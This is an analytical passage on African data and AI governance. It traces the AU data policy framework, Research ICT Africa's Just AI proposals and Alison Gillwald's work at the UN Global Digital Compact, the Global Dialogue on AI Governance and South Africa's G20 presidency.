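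The African Union's data policy gives regulators mixed advice on competition. One passage uses Facebook's merger with WhatsApp to illustrate a concentration of power that makes it "nearly impossible for local players to compete". Another gives WhatsApp as an example of a product that may benefit consumers and that crude competition rules could harm. Both points may be true, but a regulator deciding on a merger would need to know which should carry more weight.

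### What countries have done since

The framework offers guidance that member states can ignore. When it was written, an estimated 32 of Africa's 55 countries had some form of rules on personal data, and 44 now have laws on the subject. The framework may have contributed to the increase, but many governments were already working on such laws. The AU's treaty on cybersecurity and data protection, the Malabo Convention, came into force in 2023, nine years after the AU adopted it.

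The framework has had a clearer effect on policies for data as a whole. CIPESA (2025) was helping Liberia write one in line with the framework and expected it to be ready early in 2026. Officials and other groups in Mozambique have met to validate a draft national policy, according to GIZ's *The Strategic Leap of Unifying Data Governance Frameworks in Africa*. In September 2026, the UN Economic Commission for Africa reported in *ECA and partners advance ECCAS regional data governance framework* that Central African states had held consultations on a regional framework. In October 2026, AU member states validated a separate framework for health data, though it still has to go through the AU's policy process, according to allAfrica's *AU Member States Validate African Continental Health Data Governance Framework* (2026).

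Most of this progress consists of documents, and much of it depends on European money. The German agency GIZ supported the original drafting and has since helped with the rollout, with the EU joining some of the later work. The framework itself urges governments to choose "politically neutral partnerships". German funding does not show that Germany shaped the content. But governments will have to pay for regulators themselves if they want them to last.

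### RIA's Just AI Framework

RIA has made bolder proposals since Gillwald left the directorship. After a 2026 conference, it set out the ideas behind its Just AI Framework in *Rewriting the rules for an era of Just AI*. It proposes citizen-led oversight councils with legal power to suspend harmful AI systems and order their redesign, and mandatory impact assessments that draw on the knowledge of local communities. It also proposes regional hubs to rent out the specialised chips that train and run AI models, and communal trusts to manage data as a shared resource.

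RIA also proposes that the law treat an AI system's decisions on matters such as welfare or policing as "administrative action", which would have to be legal, reasonable and procedurally fair. This closely matches a right in South Africa's constitution. Other countries have similar principles, but their courts apply them differently, so this proposal too would need adapting elsewhere. RIA includes access to credit among the public functions it wants to cover, but most lenders are private companies, and the farmers in the hypothetical case would benefit only if the law covered private lenders.

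Much of this follows from positions Gillwald had already taken in co-authored work. She and her co-authors wanted affected communities to take part in decisions, supported data trusts, and thought voluntary codes inadequate. Howson and Gillwald had called for investment in "sovereign skills and infrastructure". Research ICT Africa's *Beyond fairness*, a related essay, recommends that African countries adapt imported governance models and rework them entirely where necessary, a position close to hers.

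The largest change is the proposal to let citizens' councils suspend systems. The 2022 brief recommended participation, transparency and redress, but not this power, and the AU framework gave the power to ban data processing to professional regulators. RIA also now wants data sovereignty to become "an aggressive economic development strategy", whereas Gillwald and her co-authors had warned that local storage rules could lead to unproductive protectionism or more state control over citizens.

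RIA also wants Africans to design and control technology, and rejects "access" to unequal platforms as a goal. Gillwald never thought access was enough, but her earlier work treated affordable devices and basic skills as conditions for everything else. A regional computing hub would first help universities and start-ups that already have engineers. It could eventually lead to better tools in African languages, but people without a suitable phone still could not use them.

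### Safety risks and weak institutions

Some African researchers put more weight on AI safety. Rachel Adams, who had led RIA's AI observatory, helped propose an African AI safety institute in 2025. RIA says safety should be defined by how fair a system is to the people it affects and how much self-determination it allows them. That definition leaves out too much, because a public health chatbot could belong to the community it serves and treat everyone equally, yet still give dangerous advice or leak medical records.

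Gillwald's own texts are easier to reconcile with safety research. Howson and Gillwald complained that existing frameworks lacked good methods for testing how AI models perform in the real world and seldom required outside audits. An African safety institute could supply both. It would also deal with risks beyond an oversight council's powers. A Zambian council that could make a ministry stop using a model would still be unable to stop a criminal abroad from using it to defraud Zambians.

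The other doubt is whether weak states can run such bodies. Onunwa and Shehu (2025), in *State of AI Policy in Africa 2025*, reviewed 20 African countries and found that over half had published or drafted an AI strategy, but few had backed it with budgets, laws or monitoring. Research ICT Africa acknowledges the problem. *Governance beyond ethics*, its article on its Just AI fellows, describes the continent's challenge as implementing and enforcing policy, not just writing it.

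Howson and Gillwald's objection to European law applies at least as strongly to the councils. To suspend a system, a council would need staff who can show that it does harm, courts that will uphold the decision, and a government that obeys it. A hostile government could cut the council's budget, and one that controlled the council could use it to shut down services that its critics rely on. The 2022 brief raises a similar concern that governments might abuse data sovereignty.

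Public procurement would be a more modest place to start. The AU framework's drafters already wanted governments to require suppliers to respect rights. A ministry buying an AI system could make the contract depend on an independent test and reserve the right to suspend the system if it caused harm. This would require competent officials but no new statutory body. Procurement rules would not cover private lenders, so countries would still need working data protection and competition authorities to oversee them.

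## The United Nations, the G20 and the AI summits, 2023 to 2026

The African Union's framework was advice for its member states. From 2023, Gillwald and RIA took many of the same demands to the United Nations and the G20, where African governments have to bargain with the countries whose companies build most AI systems.

### RIA's submission to the Global Digital Compact

In 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, invited proposals for a Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation that would also cover AI. Fifteen people prepared RIA's submission. Gillwald was listed first, and she and her colleague Liz Orembo were the contacts for it.

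Research ICT Africa started from the digital inequality paradox and argued that governments should manage the internet, radio spectrum and data as global public goods. Like the African Union's drafters, it reasoned that people can share data without using it up. But companies often restrict access to data, so RIA wanted regulation to keep more of it open. It also objected to how governments price scarce resources such as spectrum, which they usually sell to the highest bidders. High auction fees can slow the building of networks and raise prices for customers. RIA wanted governments to also count the benefits of cheap access for schools, small firms and public planning.

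Its most specific proposal was a "digital solidarity fund" to pay for household surveys, financed by 1% of the fees people pay to register internet domain names. Brazil already funds its digital statistics in a similar way. If each of the world's roughly 370 million registered names costs $10 a year, 1% would raise about $37 million a year, which would pay for many surveys but very few networks.

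Governments adopted the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* in September 2024 as an annex to a broader agreement, the Pact for the Future. The table compares the Compact with RIA's main demands.

| RIA's demand, 2023 | What governments agreed, 2024 |
|---|---|
| Better public statistics on digital inequality, paid for by the domain-name levy | An aim of 50% more data for monitoring the UN's development goals, broken down by income, sex and other traits, with more funding "from all sources" but no levy |
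| Cheaper access through small operators, shared spectrum and regulated wholesale prices | Support for affordable connections and local networks, with no rules on wholesale prices |
| Effective taxation of global platforms | No commitment |
| Economic rights over data, including a right for platform workers to take their work data elsewhere | A UN working group on data governance, but no such right for workers |
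| Transparent platforms that open their data to outsiders | A call on companies to be more transparent and give researchers access |
| AI companies that answer to public authorities for present and future risks | A scientific panel and an annual dialogue, neither with power over companies |

When governments accepted one of RIA's aims, they left out the measures that would have funded or enforced it. They adopted none of the demands that would have cost platforms money. Many other organisations had also asked for better data and cheaper connections, so the overlap does not prove that RIA influenced the governments.

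RIA also wrote to the advisory body on AI that Guterres set up in 2023. In *What might a just AI global governance framework look like for Africa?*, RIA warned that the new focus on AI was again drawing money and attention away from the unfinished work of getting people online, a complaint Gillwald had made about donors in 2019. It also said that rules on transparency and accountability would not be enough to change unjust outcomes. Scott Timcke was the main author of many of RIA's submissions in this period, according to RIA's *UN establishes AI governance institutions* (2025).

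### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

The Compact's promises on AI led to two new bodies within a year. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025) created a panel of 40 scientists, with no more than two from any one country, to write an annual report on what research shows about AI. The report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The resolution also created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of governments, companies, researchers and civil society.

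Neither may deal with military AI. The Dialogue lasts at most two days, its secretariat must use existing UN resources, and delegates from poorer countries depend on voluntary contributions for travel. However, member states included closing digital divides "between and within countries" in the Dialogue's purpose, and listed access to high-performance computing among its topics.

Before the first Dialogue, RIA published a special edition, *AI Futures*, to which Gillwald did not contribute. In her article for it, *Understanding the AI Governance Dialogue and what it means for Africans* (2026), Orembo explained that the meeting could not make binding decisions but could shape the norms that later agreements draw on. She wanted African delegations to arrive with a joint position based on the African Union's continental AI strategy. Otherwise, she argued, each country would keep negotiating alone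 with much stronger partners.

Delegations from 163 countries met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* notes that more than half of the written suggestions made beforehand came from Asia and Africa. The ITU reported that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most of the others put safety first. The two priorities overlap, because regulators need trained staff and access to computing power to test whether a system is safe.

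The dialogue's main product was a summary by the co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas where they saw agreement: AI's promise for development, the divides in computing power and skills, human rights and the protection of children, and the need for international cooperation. They wrote that countries need "capacity, not access alone". CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* also highlights calls for developing countries to be able to shape and govern AI as well as use it. Gillwald has argued for most of her career that access is not enough, and by 2026 diplomats generally agreed. But none of the four areas came with funding or a deadline, so African states left Geneva with no new means of solving the problem, although it had been recognised.

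Pria Chetty, who had succeeded Gillwald as RIA's director, had asked for more. Research ICT Africa's *Embedding justice from Geneva to South Africa, the Sahel and onwards* (2026) lists her four recommendations: a common foundation in human rights law, recognition that governing AI means governing data, wider access to the resources for building AI, and a roadmap with measurable steps. The roadmap would have been the most useful of these to a finance ministry, and it is the furthest from the co-chairs' text.

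The governments' split over human rights was awkward for RIA. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) pointed out that the EU, Australia and Uruguay grounded their statements in human rights law, while the Group of 77 and China, the UN's main bloc of developing countries, did not mention human rights. Almost every African state belongs to that group. Uruguay read out the group's statement as well as its own, so the omission reflects what the bloc could agree on rather than Uruguay's own views.

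The Group of 77 (2026) was much closer to RIA on resources. It called AI "first and foremost, a development issue" and asked for technology transfer, voluntary financing and stronger public institutions. It also insisted on national sovereignty and "policy space". The group therefore supports RIA's economic demands but is a less reliable ally on rights, and the allies RIA does have on rights have so far been reluctant to pay. Lawyers writing for EJIL: Talk! thought access to AI was the theme most likely to produce commitments.

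### Brazil's G20 year

Gillwald was already working on the G20 in 2024, when Brazil held the presidency. RIA contributed to that year's communiqué from the T20, the network of think tanks that advises the G20. She also worked on a UNESCO-commissioned paper on information integrity, meaning the reliability of what people read and hear.

That year, contributors to the T20 argued that AI rules protect "first-generation" rights such as privacy and free speech but neglect "second-generation" rights such as education, health care and a decent standard of living. They drew on the data justice brief that Gillwald co-wrote in 2022, and they wanted the G20 to support mandatory data sharing and coordinated competition cases against large platforms.

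### South Africa's presidency

South Africa held the G20 presidency for 2025, the first African country to do so. Gillwald advised the government and was elected co-chair of the T20's task force on digital transformation. RIA was an official "knowledge partner" of the Digital Economy Working Group and supplied papers and workshops to the officials who would negotiate the digital ministers' declaration. These roles brought Gillwald and RIA closer to the drafting of an international text than most researchers get.

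Research ICT Africa's *Leveraging the G20 and T20 for an African Digital Transformation Agenda* describes workshops that RIA held at the group's meetings in Gqeberha in April and Polokwane in June. One dealt with how to pay for statistics on digital inclusion and brought together Brazil's survey centre, the ITU and an official from Statistics South Africa. Another, on deepfakes, included TikTok's policy staff and the head of South Africa's data protection regulator. A third covered small businesses, a topic on which RIA could use its own demand-side surveys.

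The T20's final communiqué gave the G20 three digital priorities: to fund the statistics that digital policy needs; to support national and regional frameworks that govern data as a whole, in line with global efforts; and to make digital public infrastructure, such as shared identity and payment systems, "people-first". The first kept a demand from RIA's Compact submission but dropped the domain-name levy. The priorities did not include the competition cases or the mandatory data sharing proposed in Brazil.

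The T20 only gives advice, however, and the ministers' declaration was a matter for governments. Officials went through the draft paragraph by paragraph in Cape Town from 22 to 25 September. The United States did not attend, but sent a video statement in which it objected to much of the text, saw little value in negotiating it line by line, and suggested that South Africa issue it in its own name. The other delegations agreed on a text. When the ministers met on 29 September, the American representative rejected it, and it became a declaration by the chair alone, as Research ICT Africa's *Building camels, not horses* recounts.

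Most of RIA's losses came before the American veto took away the text's standing. The first draft contained strong language on marginalised communities, human rights and representation of the Global South. Negotiating delegations diluted much of it, and RIA observed that they generally preferred wording from earlier presidencies to new ideas. The final version left out rights-based AI governance and data justice, according to RIA's *A networked approach to capacity building*. The last paragraph of the final version thanked RIA by name, along with several UN agencies and three universities.

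South Africa was also promoting an AI for Africa Initiative. In September, the South Centre (2025), an intergovernmental think tank for developing countries, supported the initiative and warned that African countries could otherwise remain dependent on foreign platforms and models. The centre noted that governments were still exploring an AI for Africa Fund.

In November the G20's leaders adopted a declaration at their Johannesburg summit even though the United States boycotted it. In *From Davos to New Delhi, Rupture of Global Order Tests AI Governance*, Gillwald (2026) called the declaration "primarily a diplomatic success". She credited it with references to finance for renewable energy, fairer supply chains for critical minerals, and debt relief, but thought it avoided South Africa's bolder aims of meaningfully reforming the UN, overhauling the global financial system, and cancelling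 the poorest countries' debts.

### Gillwald's argument after Davos

That article appeared in February 2026, as governments gathered in New Delhi for the AI Impact Summit. Gillwald began by arguing that disputes over territory, oil and trade were the backdrop to a struggle for control of AI and the resources needed to build it. She cited the Trump administration's National Security Strategy and took its term "strategic assets" to mean data infrastructure and AI systems.

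She then turned to a speech that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, had given at Davos the month before. Carney had admitted that the rules-based international order never applied its rules equally, and that economic integration could become "the source of your subordination". He called on middle powers, countries with some influence but less than the United States or China, to build a better order. Gillwald welcomed the admission but pointed out that poorer countries had said the same for decades. She argued that Western middle powers had put up with the old order during the unequal distribution of pandemic vaccines and Africa's debt crises, but objected when American tariffs and threats against Greenland affected them.

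She said many poorer countries worry less about the weakening of the World Trade Organization or the International Monetary Fund than about the instability that follows. The talk at Davos, she said, had also ignored how AI amplifies inequality. She saw a similar retreat in diplomatic language, where "human-centric" had replaced human rights, inclusion had replaced equity, and responsibility had replaced justice.

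South Africa's G20 presidency was her main evidence against relying on middle powers. Several working groups, including a task force on AI and data governance, had ended with weak chair's statements instead of ministerial declarations. She blamed "dominant Western democracies" and international agencies that feared American funding cuts. When the United States excluded South Africa from the 2026 meetings, the middle powers "said little and did nothing". She asked what they could offer the Global South that BRICS, the group of emerging economies founded by Brazil, Russia, India and China, did not already.

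She concluded that states outside the leading powers should push for fundamental reform of international institutions, with sovereign states taking part as equals and committed to redressing inequality. She described the problem in more detail than the remedy, and did not say which institution to reform first, who would pay, or what states should do if a powerful member refuses. BRICS is also a strange alternative to domination by AI powers, because China is one of them. The BRICS statement she praised as "far stronger" than the G20's was also a non-binding declaration.

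Her account of who weakened the G20 texts is also incomplete. RIA described negotiators from many countries inserting their own priorities and did not single out Western ones. Western governments were also not the only source of the change in language she had criticised. At the UN five months after her article, the Group of 77 spoke of "people-centred" AI and left out human rights.

### Consensus without the United States

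RIA took a more hopeful view of the same G20 negotiations. It compared the ministers' text to a camel, the proverbial "horse designed by a committee", and pointed out that camels do well in harsh conditions. Every delegation in the room had accepted the text at a time when any agreement was becoming rare. The leaders' declaration in November further supports this view, because the other members went ahead without the United States.

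The two outcomes suggest that American opposition alone does not decide whether the G20 reaches agreement. The G20 works by consensus, and in September the presidency gave way to the American objection, but in November the leaders endorsed a text despite it. Much depends on how willing the host and the other members are to proceed without the United States. Gillwald would reply that they were willing only because the text committed them to little, and the dilution she and RIA both described supports that. Members can agree without the United States, but they have not yet done so on the more demanding parts of Gillwald's agenda.

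It is also harder when the United States chairs the G20. For its 2026 presidency, it chose to focus on cutting regulation, securing affordable energy, and developing new technologies. African governments may well want new technologies and affordable energy, since unreliable electricity holds back data centres as well as households. But none of these themes covers inequality or control over data, and South Africa, which had put both on the agenda, has no seat at the meetings.

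### What non-binding texts can change

The Compact was not binding, but it led to a scientific panel and a global forum in less than two years. Declarations also supply wording for the next negotiation. If delegates prefer language from earlier presidencies, as RIA found in Cape Town, a phrase that gets into one text has a better chance of appearing in the next. A sentence about statistics or data governance is therefore worth fighting over. This also makes the September veto more damaging than it looks, because future negotiators can dismiss a chair's declaration as one country's opinion.

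Funding has followed much more slowly. In *Another Commission for Global AI Governance*, Munga (2026), an analyst at the Carnegie Endowment think tank, examined the record of an older UN commission on broadband. Over fifteen years, the commission issued more than 70 policy recommendations and helped start a project to connect schools, but it missed its target of getting everyone online. Munga also noted that a $60 billion Africa AI Fund announced in a 2025 declaration had yet to get under way. Africa has less than 1% of the world's data centre capacity.

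At the New Delhi summit, Guterres called for a $3 billion global fund to help developing countries with AI, according to UN News' *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund* (2026). That is a twentieth of what the Africa fund alone was supposed to raise. In July, he was still contrasting the "hundreds of billions of dollars" of private AI investment with the "trickle" reaching many developing countries, according to Global Issues' *Global AI Governance Cannot Wait As the Digital Divide Widens* (2026). The Eastleigh Voice's *UN chief António Guterres calls for Global AI Fund* reported that more than 20 countries, including China, have nominated centres for a UN-backed training network. That is a more tangible result than most of the declarations have had.

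The next Dialogue is due in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Its co-chairs, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, have to consult governments on shared priorities for AI governance. African governments could use those consultations to ask for a commitment that others can check, such as a fixed sum for national surveys or a set amount of computing time for African universities. The General Assembly can decide whether to continue the panel and the Dialogue when it reviews the Compact in its session starting in September 2027.

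Some of Gillwald's proposals do not need international agreement. South Africa could pay for regular digital surveys from its own budget, whatever the G20 decides. In mid-2026 she was appointed to the country's AI advisory panel, where she can make the case for these surveys directly to the government.
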